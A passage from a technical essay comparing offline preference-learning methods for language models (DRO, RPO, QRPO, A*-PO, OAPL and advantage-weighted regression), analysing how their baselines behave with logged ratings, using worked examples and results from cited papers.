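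The learning-rate test from the previous section gives indirect evidence that memorisation was probably not a serious problem in that experiment. The win rate rose slightly each time Richemond and colleagues raised the value network's learning rate, but it should have fallen if the network had been taking signal away from the policy. Training ran for 40,000 steps of 32 triplets, or about five passes through the full dataset, so the network had some opportunity to memorise. But with four responses per prompt, it could not have absorbed all the signal even with unlimited training.

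A direct test would take little compute. One could train DRO on one random response to each of the 63,967 prompts, and compare the results with training on all four responses to about 16,000 of them. Both runs would use the same number of triplets, so the difference in results would show how much DRO depends on repeated prompts. Until someone runs such a test, the published results support DRO only for learning from several individually rated responses per prompt, which is an easier problem than the one that motivates the method.

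### How much the value network helped

Richemond and colleagues tested simpler designs for the value function. They trained the 770-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps, a quarter as long as their main run, and varied whether the policy and the value function V had separate networks and whether V gave a single value or multiple values. The table shows win rates over the starting model.

| | Single value | Multiple values |
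|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

With separate networks, the multiple-value version gained 4.5 points and won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the single-value version. This is the paper's closest test of a constant baseline, and the loss from using one is moderate. That may be because UltraFeedback prompts differ less in soft value than the easy and hard prompts above, or because the value network captured only part of the difference between UltraFeedback prompts. The ablation cannot distinguish these explanations.

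The meaning of "multiple values" is also not entirely clear. The paper's implementation section first contrasts a single value per batch with a value per token, then refers to multiple values across the batch. An appendix describes the single-value version as state-independent, which suggests that the alternative is a separate value for each prompt. The theory needs only one value per prompt, but a value per token is also a reasonable design. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* trains its value network at every token, with each value estimating the reward still to come minus the remaining log-ratio terms. If the tokens include response tokens, however, the later values can depend on the response and are then no longer baselines for the prompt alone. The 4.5 points could come from separating prompts, from the extra token-level values, or from both.

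Sharing a network reduced performance much more, by 14 to 21 points. The shared version used the policy's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates token probabilities, as its value outputs, so any update to V directly changed the policy. This is a rather severe form of sharing, so the result doesn't rule out a small value network that takes the language model's internal state as input. *FlowRL* (2025) takes this approach for its learned partition function, using the average of the model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt.

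Two later papers differ on whether such a learned function is worth having. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced FlowRL's learned log Z(x) with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy rose from 35.61% to 36.19%. They argue that a newly initialised network cannot learn a complicated function of the prompt in the few hundred updates such training usually lasts. They also found gradient norms above one million in 55 of 421 steps in training logs from FlowRL.

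In *Beyond Normalization*, by contrast, Kim and colleagues treat the learned partition function as a useful estimate of how often the model succeeds on a prompt. They measure divergence from the policy before the update instead of from a frozen reference model, and show that the success rate equals τ log Z(x) minus τ times a KL divergence. In their experiments the second term stayed below 0.004. The relation also holds in the running example, where the soft values of 0.968 and 0.082 exceed the success rates of 95% and 5% by only 0.018 and 0.032. They used the estimates to select prompts with a success rate near 50%, and their method outperformed FlowRL on mathematics and code.

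The two findings are compatible. Both methods generate several new responses to each prompt during training. When responses come from the current policy, a baseline does not change the expected update, so random numbers can be harmless on average even if a learned estimate contains information about difficulty. With logged responses, a baseline can change the expected update. The noise experiment is therefore weak evidence against the value network in DRO, although the explanation given for its result, that a new network has too little time to learn, could well apply to DRO too.

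### Removing the value network

One can also eliminate V algebraically. Define

s(x, y) = r(x, y) − τ × log-ratio(y),

which is the soft value that one response implies under the current policy. At the optimum, every response to a prompt implies the same soft value, V*(x). Substituting the best baseline for a given policy, which is the average of s over responses from μ, gives a loss for the policy alone:

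L(π) = ½ E[Var(s(x, y))],

where the variance is over responses to the same prompt and the average is over prompts. Training makes the implied soft values agree with one another, without ever needing to know what they should be.

With a single response per prompt, the sample variance is zero whatever the policy does. This is the memorising solution again, because eliminating V amounts to fitting it perfectly. Richemond and colleagues note that one sample is not enough to estimate the variance.

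With two responses it becomes possible. The variance of a quantity is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, so the loss becomes

¼ E[(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − τ(log-ratio(y₁) − log-ratio(y₂)))²].

(The DRO paper prints ½ in place of ¼, which doesn't affect the optimum.) The difference in log-ratios now has to match the difference in rewards. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, derive the same regression by the subtraction that DPO uses. In each round of training, their method measures log-ratios from the current policy instead of a frozen reference model. It takes one response from that policy and the other from either the policy or a fixed dataset.

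If the data records only which response a person preferred, an indicator of 1 or 0 can replace the reward difference. This gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024). If h is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, counting the pair in both orders gives the loss (h − 1/τ)² + h², which is smallest at h = 1/(2τ). Every pair therefore has the same target gap, however strong the preference. In the running example, regression on rewards sets a gap of 1 between a good and a bad response, while IPO sets it to 0.5.

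The replacement needs justification because an indicator for one pair is not simply a noisy measurement of a reward difference. Azar and colleagues show that it works because the two responses come from the same distribution, and that the reward it implies is the probability that a response beats a random draw from μ. Using pairs removes the need for a value network, but their proof that the optimum is unique still assumes that μ and the reference policy cover the same responses, as Theorem 1 does.

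The method can use more than two responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues use the variance over any number of responses and prove that the loss has a unique optimum if the sampling distribution covers everything the reference policy can produce. In their update, the weights on each prompt's responses sum to zero, which removes the general push towards or away from the logged responses that a wrong baseline creates. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) likewise replaces a learned Z with an estimate from the batch. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on one response per prompt, but only after estimating V* from eight earlier responses to that prompt.

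For logs with one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues propose an approximation called DRO-P, where P stands for policy. It calculates the variance of s across a training batch in which each response answers a different prompt, so it needs neither a second response per prompt nor a value network.

However, the batch variance also includes differences between prompts. It equals the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' average implied soft values, and only the first part should count toward the loss. In a batch with equal numbers of the easy and hard prompts, the within-prompt part is 0.0475 at the start of training and the between-prompt part is 0.2025, so about 81% of the loss comes from differences in prompt difficulty. Training can reduce the between-prompt part by making all logged responses to easy prompts more likely and those to hard prompts less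 likely, regardless of their quality.

DRO-P is equivalent to using a constant baseline. The variance of a set of numbers is their mean squared distance from the best single constant, so DRO-P minimises the DRO loss with one V shared across each batch. In the example, that constant starts at 0.5. Because all prompts in a batch share the same V, DRO-P gets worse as prompts vary more in difficulty.

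Richemond and colleagues report that DRO-P trained without collapsing and could beat the starting model, but was less competitive than DRO-V. They give no win rates for DRO-P. They take the result as support for training a value function along with the policy, which seems fair, although some of the gap may come from noise in DRO-P's batch variance.

The DRO-P algorithm as printed would need a correction before use on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Differentiating the batch variance multiplies each response's gradient by its reward minus the batch average, but the algorithm multiplies it by the reward alone. The difference matters little for the UltraFeedback scores, which Richemond and colleagues had normalised to an average of zero. But with ratings of 1 and 0, a thumbs-down would contribute nothing to the reward term, so the update would raise the probability of well-rated responses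 without directly lowering that of bad ones.

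## Calculating the baseline instead of learning it

DRO-V learns a baseline for each prompt, and DRO-P uses one baseline for a whole batch. Three methods from 2025 calculate the baseline instead. They don't need a value network, which could memorise the ratings, but each method needs more data than one rating per prompt.

| Method | Proposed by | Source of the baseline | Data needed beyond one rating per prompt |
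|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO) | Faye and colleagues | A sum over the logged responses | Several rated responses to each prompt |
| Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) | Matrenok and colleagues | A known constant, because ranks replace rewards | New responses from the reference policy and a way to score them |
| A*-PO | Brantley and colleagues | An average over reference responses | Scored reference responses, and scored responses from the current policy throughout training |

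### RPO: a sum over the logged responses

From the sum that defines Z(x), Faye and colleagues keep the terms for the logged responses y₁, y₂, … to the prompt and drop the rest:

Ẑ(x) = Σ πref(yⱼ|x) exp(rⱼ/τ)

V̂(x) = τ log Ẑ(x).

The policy then learns by regression, as in DRO, with (r − V̂(x))/τ as the target for each log-ratio.

Every dropped term is positive, so V̂ is always too low. The error is small if the logged responses carry nearly all of the reference policy's probability, as they might for a multiple-choice question. For open-ended text they carry almost none of it. Take a prompt with a single logged response y and rating r:

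V̂(x) = r + τ log πref(y|x)

target log-ratio = (r − V̂(x))/τ = −log πref(y|x).

Adding log πref(y|x) to this target gives a target of zero for log π(y|x), which means π(y|x) = 1. The rating cancels, so a thumbs-down and a thumbs-up produce the same target, and the policy learns to imitate both the bad response and the good one.

The sample-average estimate from the background section fails in a different way. With one response, its target log-ratio is zero, so training doesn't move the policy away from the reference. The estimate has no πref factor because sampling from the reference policy already makes likely responses appear more often. If the response came from another distribution μ, the usual correction is to average πref exp(r/τ)/μ, and with one response this gives the target π(y|x) = μ(y|x). In all three cases, the rating appears in both the reward and the baseline and cancels out.

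With more responses, the ratings do affect the targets, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a prompt has a 60-token response with reward −1 and a 100-token response with reward +1, every token has a log-probability of −1 under the reference policy, and τ = 1. The shorter response dominates the sum, so V̂ is −61 and the target log-ratios are +60 and +62. If the reference policy's rewards had a standard normal distribution, the soft value would be 0.5 and the correct targets would be −1.5 and +0.5. The estimated targets still differ by 2, but both are 61.5 too high, which pushes the policy towards imitating both responses.

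Faye and colleagues acknowledge that V̂ may be inaccurate when the log lacks diverse, high-quality responses. They tested RPO with three sizes of Flan-T5 on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. Two language models, Mistral and LLaMA, judged the results.

| RPO's win rate | 77M | 783M | 2.85B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over DRO, Mistral judge | 84.0% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Over DRO, LLaMA judge | 65.3% | 74.8% | 67.2% |
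| Over the supervised baseline, Mistral judge | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Over the supervised baseline, LLaMA judge | 63.7% | 73.0% | 68.4% |

RPO wins every comparison, but its margin over DRO changes by 10 to 19 points depending on the judge. The supervised baseline appears to be the Flan-T5 starting model. RPO's win rates against that model and against DRO differ by at most two points, which suggests that DRO learned very little in these runs. In the original experiments, DRO-V beat its starting model about 80% of the time on the same dataset with similar models. Poor tuning of DRO would explain the difference.

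Faye and colleagues also chose unusual evaluation prompts, 1,000 UltraFeedback examples whose logged response had the top score of 10, which leaves out prompts that none of the logged models answered very well. They used ROUGE-L to measure how much the trained models' text overlapped with these responses. The largest RPO model scored 0.297 and the largest DRO model 0.250. A method that mostly imitates the logged responses would do well on ROUGE-L, and might score well with the judges too, since many of the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses are stronger than Flan-T5.

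The temperature results also fit the imitation account. Raising τ from 1 to 5 cuts the ratings' weight in the targets to a fifth but leaves the push towards imitation, −log πref(y|x), unchanged. RPO's win rate over the supervised baseline moved by less than half a point with the Mistral judge and by less than three points with the LLaMA judge. However, RPO stayed fairly close to the reference policy in the later tests on larger models, which is surprising for targets of this size unless training stopped far short of them or the code scales log-probabilities by length. Repeating the training with shuffled ratings would show how much the ratings contributed.

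### QRPO: ranks in place of rewards

Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that Z(x) can be calculated exactly. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over reference responses, so it depends only on the distribution of their rewards. Anyone who knows that distribution can calculate Z(x) without summing over all possible responses.

The distribution of raw rewards is unknown and differs between prompts. QRPO therefore replaces the reward of a response with its rank q(x, y), the probability that a new reference response to the same prompt scores no higher. If scores are continuous, the ranks of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because 30% of the responses must fall in the bottom 30%, and so on for every other percentage. The average is then a simple integral:

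Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/τ) dq = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1).

Z no longer depends on the prompt. At τ = 0.1, Z is 0.1 × (22,026 − 1), or about 2,203, so the baseline τ log Z is 0.770 for every prompt.

| Rank among reference responses | Target log-ratio at τ = 0.1 | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (best) | +2.30 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.9 | +1.30 | 3.7 times as likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 (median) | −2.70 | 1/15 as likely |
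| 0 (worst) | −7.70 | 1/2,200 as likely |

At τ = 0.1, only responses in the top 23% become more likely, and none becomes more than 1/τ = 10 times as likely. At τ = 0.01, the baseline is 0.954, so only responses in the top 5% become more likely.

This qualifies an advantage that Matrenok and colleagues see in absolute ratings, which is that training need not lower the probability of good responses along with bad ones. In one of their datasets, the preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. At τ = 0.01 and below, both became less likely, because 0.91 is below the threshold at those temperatures. But their best chat results came from very low temperatures. They attribute this to generalisation, in which lowering the probability of poor responses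 more than that of good ones indirectly raises the probability of better responses that are not in the data. They also report that such runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply, and they advise against low temperatures when a model has to keep many different skills.

Ranks correct for easy and hard prompts because each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt. But they discard the distances between scores. If the reference policy's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, their ranks still run from 0 to 1, and training will optimize for differences that may be noise in the scorer. The optimal policy for ranks is therefore not the optimal policy for the original reward.

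Applying a function f to the rank can partly restore the distances, and Z is then ∫₀¹ exp(f(q)/τ) dq. A suitable f can give the reference rewards a normal distribution, for example. Matrenok and colleagues leave most of these variants for later work. In preliminary runs, the logarithm of the rank did slightly worse than the rank itself.

### Where the figure of 10^40 samples comes from

The alternative is to keep the raw reward and estimate Z(x) by sampling. Suppose the reference policy's rewards on a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and τ = 0.1. Then log Z is 1/(2τ²) = 50, and the soft value, τ log Z, is 5. Rewards near 10 contribute most to the average of exp(r/τ), because up to 10 the exponential grows faster than the probability density falls. A reward above 10 has a probability of about 1 in 10^23, so no practical sample will contain one. With ten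 samples, the estimated soft value depends almost entirely on the highest reward and is typically about 1.3 instead of 5.

For a very large number of samples n, Matrenok and colleagues derive the standard deviation of the estimated log Z:

√((exp(1/τ²) − 1)/n).

It falls to 1 when n reaches e^100, which they round to 10^40. (The exact value is nearer 10^43, but neither number is feasible.)

The calculation is correct for a normal distribution, but it does not establish a general limit because it depends on rewards ten standard deviations above the mean, which a real scorer may never produce. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z(x) depends only on how often the reference policy succeeds, so a few samples give a usable estimate unless success is rare.

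### How many reference responses QRPO needs

In QRPO, the noise is in the estimated rank instead of in Z. QRPO estimates the rank as the share of n reference responses that score no higher, and for a response with true rank q, the standard deviation of that share is √(q(1 − q)/n). With ten reference responses, the error for a median response is about 0.16 in rank, or 1.6 in target log-ratio at τ = 0.1. This is a lot of noise for a single example, but the estimated rank is right on average and enters linearly inside the squared error, so the noise doesn't shift the optimum, given enough prompts.

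Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. With one reference response, the estimated rank can only be 0 or 1, so the target log-ratio at τ = 0.1 is either −7.70 or +2.30. The absolute rating is then used only to compare the response with one other response to the same prompt, which effectively makes the two a pair.

They varied the number of reference responses for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Performance rose steadily with more of them when the reference policy had written the training responses, but one or three were enough when a stronger model had. A stronger model's responses mostly outscore everything the reference policy produces, so extra samples barely change their ranks. The number needed also depends on the temperature τ. At τ = 0.003 the threshold is the top 1.7%, and twenty samples are too few to show whether a response belongs there.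 At that temperature, training on the reference policy's own responses needed many reference samples to come close to training on the stronger model's.

### Ranks of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

With only two possible ratings, ranks are no longer spread evenly. Let p be the reference policy's chance of a good response. A good response has rank 1. A bad response has rank 1 − p, because every other bad response scores no higher. Z then depends on the prompt again:

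Z(x) = p exp(1/τ) + (1 − p) exp((1 − p)/τ).

Matrenok and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, and estimate p by counting. They include the formula for completeness and leave its noise as an open question.

Using ranks also shrinks the gap between a good and a bad response to p, the probability of a good response, so the gap nearly vanishes where good responses are rare. On the hard prompt from the running example, bad responses have a rank of 0.95. At τ = 0.1, the optimal policy for the raw ratings would raise the probability of a good response from 5% to 99.9%, while the optimal policy for ranks would raise it only to 8%. Once p has been estimated, ranks are unnecessary, because p is enough to calculate the soft value of the raw ratings.

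A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has no scores for reference responses. A developer would first have to train a reward model on the log, as Meta did with heart reactions, and then use it to score both the logged and the reference responses. The model's continuous scores would make the ranks roughly uniform, but QRPO would then be learning from predicted ratings. A developer with such a model can also score two responses to any prompt and train DPO on the pair. Since pairs are then available, QRPO is only worth choosing if it makes better use of the scores than DPO does.

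At least one large-scale project has used QRPO. *Apertus* (2025) reports using a length-normalised form of it to align open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The Swiss AI Initiative backed both QRPO and Apertus, so this isn't fully independent support. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists DPO for preference alignment instead, but the newer pipeline also adds a reinforcement learning stage, so the switch is weak evidence about which method is better.

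### A*-PO: estimate the soft value first, then sample again

Brantley and colleagues train models on mathematics problems for which a program can check the final answer, giving a reward of 1 or 0. A*-PO has two stages:

1. Before training, the reference policy writes eight responses to each problem. The estimated soft value V̂(x) is τ₁ times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/τ₁).
2. During training, the current policy writes one new response to each problem in the batch. The update reduces the squared difference between τ₂ × log-ratio and r − V̂(x).

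The baseline for a second-stage response does not include that response's own rating, so subtracting the baseline does not cancel the rating. Even with one reference response, the target would be the difference between the rewards for two separate responses.

The method can use eight samples rather than 10^40 because the reward is binary. The paper's error bound depends on the smaller of exp(1/τ) − 1 and 1/p, where τ is the temperature and p is the reference policy's lowest success rate on any problem. If the policy solves every problem at least 5% of the time, that factor is at most 20, however low the temperature. The bound requires a success rate above zero on every problem, but even then, eight samples can all fail when the rate is low. At a 5% success rate, this happens about two times in three.

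In theory τ₁ and τ₂ are the same temperature, but Brantley and colleagues set τ₁ to 0.5 and τ₂ to 0.001. If both were 0.001, V̂ would be almost exactly 1 when any of the eight responses was correct and 0 when none was. With τ₁ = 0.5, one correct response in eight gives 0.29. The regression targets then make little sense taken literally, because a correct answer to that problem would have a target log-ratio of about 700, far larger than the model can reach.

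A*-PO can tolerate this because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, so errors in V̂ mostly add noise. Consistent with this, as the number of reference responses increased from 1 to 32, accuracy rose at first and levelled off at about eight. Because A*-PO relies on fresh responses, its results provide little evidence of how accurate a baseline must be for training on a fixed log.

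A*-PO does well at training reasoning models. The table compares it, on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with REBEL, Gao and colleagues' regression on reward differences, and with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a value network, while GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Training time (hours) | KL divergence from the reference policy | Accuracy on MATH500 |
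|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 0.078 | 76.2% |

On models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, A*-PO was again the fastest but scored 0.2 and 0.8 points below the most accurate method. On a task with much longer responses, it trained in 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, and reached about the same average accuracy. Dropping every problem that the reference policy failed all eight times cut training time by a further 28% without lowering accuracy.

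A developer with only a log can't do any of this, because the second stage needs a reward for text generated during the training step itself. A program can supply that reward for mathematics, and a reward model might supply it for conversation.

### Successors in 2026

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, remove the need for fresh responses at every step. Their method, OAPL, uses a frozen copy of the policy to generate a group of responses to each prompt. It uses these responses both to estimate V* and to train the current policy, with the frozen copy as the reference policy. After a set number of updates, OAPL replaces the frozen copy with the current policy and discards the old responses.

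With 50 updates between replacements, OAPL beat GRPO on three sets of competition mathematics problems. On programming tasks, with eight responses per prompt and about 400 updates between replacements, a model trained with OAPL matched an existing model, DeepCoder, while using about 200,000 generated training responses instead of 650,000. Ritter and colleagues could not reproduce the score that DeepCoder's developers had reported, and measured a lower one in these tests. *KARL* (2026) reports that OAPL also trained large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, without the extra stabilising measures that GRPO has needed.

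Because OAPL trains on stored responses, the baseline again affects the direction of the updates. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) show in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that OAPL's baseline formula errs in an unhelpful direction. Each response's reward counts towards its own baseline, so good responses get a higher baseline than bad ones. With groups of two, a 50% success rate and τ = 1, the target log-ratio averages +0.19 for a good response and −0.31 for a bad one, and the implied probabilities sum to 0.97 instead of 1.

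A sum below 1 was also the more harmful case in the earlier example with a constant baseline. Sakhi and colleagues find that such a sum makes the policy favour high-reward responses more strongly than the objective specifies and makes it very sensitive to small errors. A sum above 1 makes the policy more cautious than intended. They therefore deliberately set the baseline low, at the group's average reward minus τ. This shortfall is mild compared with the shortfall of about 60 in the RPO example.

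In their experiments with Qwen3-8B and groups of four, this baseline remained stable at temperatures down to 0.001 and with responses up to 256 updates old. OAPL collapsed or became erratic under the harder conditions. However, they ran OAPL with a single temperature, whereas Ritter and colleagues use a higher temperature for the baseline, which brings the baseline closer to the average reward. The comparison therefore tests OAPL's formula more than the method as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

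A still simpler choice is to use the average reward, as the Chinese developer Moonshot did for its Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The average reward is never above the soft value, so this baseline also tends to be too low. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the resulting policy and prove that using this baseline amounts to adding a second penalty to the objective, the χ² divergence, which punishes large increases in probability more heavily than the KL divergence does. The added penalty restrains the policy most when success is rare. On the hard prompt at τ = 0.1, their solution raises the share of good responses from 5% to 57%, compared with 99.9% for the exact soft value.

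Using the average reward can still work better when samples are few, even though it gives up that much of the theoretical optimum. With eight responses to the hard prompt, the estimated soft value is either 0 or at least 0.79, while the true value is 0.70. The estimated average reward is usually 0 or 0.125, while the true value is 0.05, so the targets vary far less from one group to the next. In mathematics experiments, Xu and colleagues found that training with the average reward was more stable and more accurate than GRPO.

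These successors relax A*-PO's requirement for fresh responses but still need a group of scored responses to every prompt. Ritter and colleagues mention offline human data as a direction for future work. With only one logged response per prompt, OAPL's target log-ratio would again be zero.

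## Advantage-weighted regression: imitating better responses more

DRO and the methods that calculate a baseline give each response a target log-ratio, and an error in the baseline shifts that target. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) instead trains the model to imitate the logged responses, with more weight on the better ones. Because AWR sets no target, it is far less sensitive to the baseline, but the model also learns to imitate responses that users disliked.

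### From reward weights to advantage weights

Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression in 2007 as a method for controlling robots. In each round the current policy acts, and the next policy imitates those actions with a weight of exp(r/τ) on each. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtracted a baseline from the reward and reused data from earlier rounds. For prompts and responses, their derivation has three steps:

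1. Maximise the average advantage, r(x, y) − V(x), of the policy's responses, subject to a limit on the KL divergence from the data distribution μ.
2. Solve this as in the background section, with μ in place of πref. The solution is π*(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/τ) / Z(x).
3. A neural network may not be able to represent π* exactly, so pick the policy within its reach that minimises KL(π* ‖ π). This step is a projection of π* onto the model class.

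Only one part of KL(π* ‖ π) depends on π, namely the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from π*. Because π* is a reweighted version of μ, the same average can use logged responses, each with weight exp((r − V)/τ)/Z(x). Peng and colleagues drop the factor 1/Z(x), which leaves

L(π) = −E[exp((r(x, y) − V(x))/τ) log π(y|x)],

where the average is over the log. Setting V(x) to zero gives back the weights of reward-weighted regression. Peng and colleagues fit V(x) by ordinary regression on the rewards, so it estimates the average reward of the logged responses and not the soft value.

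The original objective amounts to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), while the projection minimises KL(π* ‖ π). Both lead to π* when the network can represent it. When it can't, KL(π* ‖ π) heavily penalises a policy for missing any response that π* favours, so the fitted policy spreads out and may give probability to poor responses in between. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, compared the two directions on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to its starting point 70% of the time with KL(π* ‖ π) and 88.5% with KL(π ‖ π*). However, their version of KL(π* ‖ π) contrasts several responses to each prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about AWR.

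### Why the baseline cancels

Take a single prompt and let W(x) be the average of exp(r/τ) over responses from μ. Dividing the weighted data by W(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_w(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / W(x).

The prompt's contribution to the loss is then

exp(−V(x)/τ) W(x) × [KL(π_w ‖ π) + a constant].

V(x) appears only in the factor at the front, which is positive for any V(x). The term in brackets is smallest at π = π_w. A policy that can set its probabilities separately for every prompt can reach this minimum on all of them, so the baseline affects how much weight each prompt gets but not the optimum. In DRO, by contrast, V(x) is inside the square, so it changes the target.

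The easy and hard prompts from earlier sections show the difference. The table assumes that τ = 1 and that the logged responses were sampled from the reference policy.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a good response, V = soft value | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Weight of a bad response, V = soft value | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Weight of a good response, V = 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Weight of a bad response, V = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
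| Total weight of the prompt, V = soft value | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total weight of the prompt, V = 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.66 |
| Good responses under the optimal policy, either baseline | 98.1% | 12.5% |

A good response always has e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of a bad one to the same prompt. No policy could meet the DRO targets because their totals were 1.60 and 0.66. In AWR, the same totals only make the easy prompt count 2.4 times as much as the hard one.

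A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so the prompts' relative weights matter. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, reward-weighted regression had an average return of 1,400, compared with 9,136 for AWR. Part of that gap comes from AWR's reuse of old data, but when Peng and colleagues removed only the baseline, performance still fell noticeably.

Low temperatures make the imbalance extreme. At τ = 0.1, with the average reward as the baseline, the hard prompt has a total weight of 669 and the easy prompt 1.6. Peng and colleagues cap large weights to keep the gradients from exploding, but a cap breaks the cancellation. With a cap of 20, a good response to the hard prompt has only 33 times the weight of a bad one, instead of 22,000 times. If V were the soft value, the good response's weight would be just under 20, so the cap would have no effect.

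The proof also requires that V depend on the prompt alone. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) use the same exponential weights and divide each by an estimate of Z(x) calculated from the responses in the training batch. Most of those responses answer other prompts and have almost no probability as answers to this one, so the response's own term dominates the sum. Dividing by that term cancels exp(r/τ), so the rating has almost no effect on the weight. RPO's formula fails in the same way with one response per prompt. Du and colleagues report an average gain of 7.16% over DPO, but if their code follows the printed algorithm, the ratings may have contributed little to that gain.

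### The pull is towards the data

AWR's optimum contains μ where DRO's contains πref, so AWR pulls the policy toward the log. In the earlier example, where two responses are equally good but A makes up 90% of the log, AWR moves the policy to 90% A at every temperature and with every baseline. DRO with the right baseline leaves it at the reference policy's 50%. AWR's insensitivity to the baseline therefore doesn't make it more accurate on the original objective. The pull toward the log may well be welcome if a stronger model wrote it, but if the log comes from an older and weaker model, AWR will train the new model to write like the old one.

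Multiplying each weight by πref(y|x)/μ(y|x) would restore the pull towards the reference policy. This requires the probability that the original system gave to each response, which a product log may not record. The ratio is also very noisy for long responses.

### Disliked responses still count as examples

An exponential is always positive, so every logged response gets some weight, including those with a thumbs-down. The size of the weight depends on the temperature. The table shows the hard prompt, where 5% of the logged responses are good.

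| Temperature | Weight of a good response relative to a bad one | Share of training weight on good responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% |

At τ = 1, seven eighths of the training on this prompt teaches the model to write bad answers. That is still an improvement on the log and the correct optimum for such a strong penalty, but a developer with thumbs-down data probably doesn't want the model to keep imitating disliked answers.

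Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, ran into this problem with an early chat model of 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 100,000 responses, some of them rejected answers from preference datasets. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts:

| Method | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, the starting point | 6.29 |
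| Reward-weighted regression | 5.31 |
| Fine-tuning on above-average responses only | 5.78 |
| Conditioning on the score | 6.47 |
| PPO | 6.62 |

Reward-weighted regression made the model worse because its settings gave good and bad responses similar weights. Hu and colleagues scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1 and set the temperature to 5. Most scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, so the best responses had less than three times the weight of the worst. Training was close to plain imitation of a mixture that contained many bad answers. Conditioning on the score worked better with the same data. In that method, each response's score is included in the prompt during training, and a high score is requested when the model is used. The model can therefore learn from bad responses without producing them by default.

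A small temperature τ or a filter keeps the model from imitating bad answers. As τ approaches zero, AWR with binary ratings becomes fine-tuning on the good responses alone. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that, with rewards of 1 and 0 and data from the reference policy, this fine-tuning maximises a lower bound on the policy's average reward. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's. It is tight near u = 1 and loosens as the policy moves away from the reference policy.

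### One response per prompt

When a prompt has only one logged response, its loss is −w log π(y|x), where the weight w is positive. This loss is lowest at π(y|x) = 1, whether the user clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result that AWR converges to copying the logged actions if each situation in the data appears with only one action.

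They demonstrated it with BitFlip, a game played on a row of N bits. The player flips one bit at a time for five steps, gaining a point for each 0 turned into a 1 and losing one for the reverse. With many bits, the same position almost never occurs twice. AWR's performance began to deteriorate at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to gain even one point. The paper's remedy is to learn a function that predicts the reward of any action, then train on several sampled actions per position. For language models, this means fitting a reward model to the log and using it to score new responses.

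The theorem applies to a perfect fit, and real training can stop well short of one. Kozakowski and colleagues note that robot-control data almost always has one action per situation, yet AWR does well there. Peng and colleagues found that, on fixed datasets of a million steps, it matched or beat the policies that had collected the data. What the network learns from one situation carries over to similar ones, as it would between similar prompts in a log of ratings. If a thousand similar easy prompts act as one, AWR at τ = 1 lowers the share of bad responses from 5% to 1.9%, as intended. This depends on stopping training before the network memorises individual responses.

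If the value network memorises the ratings, every advantage is zero. Every AWR weight is then exp(0) = 1, so the policy is trained to imitate all the logged responses equally, whereas a DRO policy would stay unchanged.

### A-LoL: dropping the responses below the baseline

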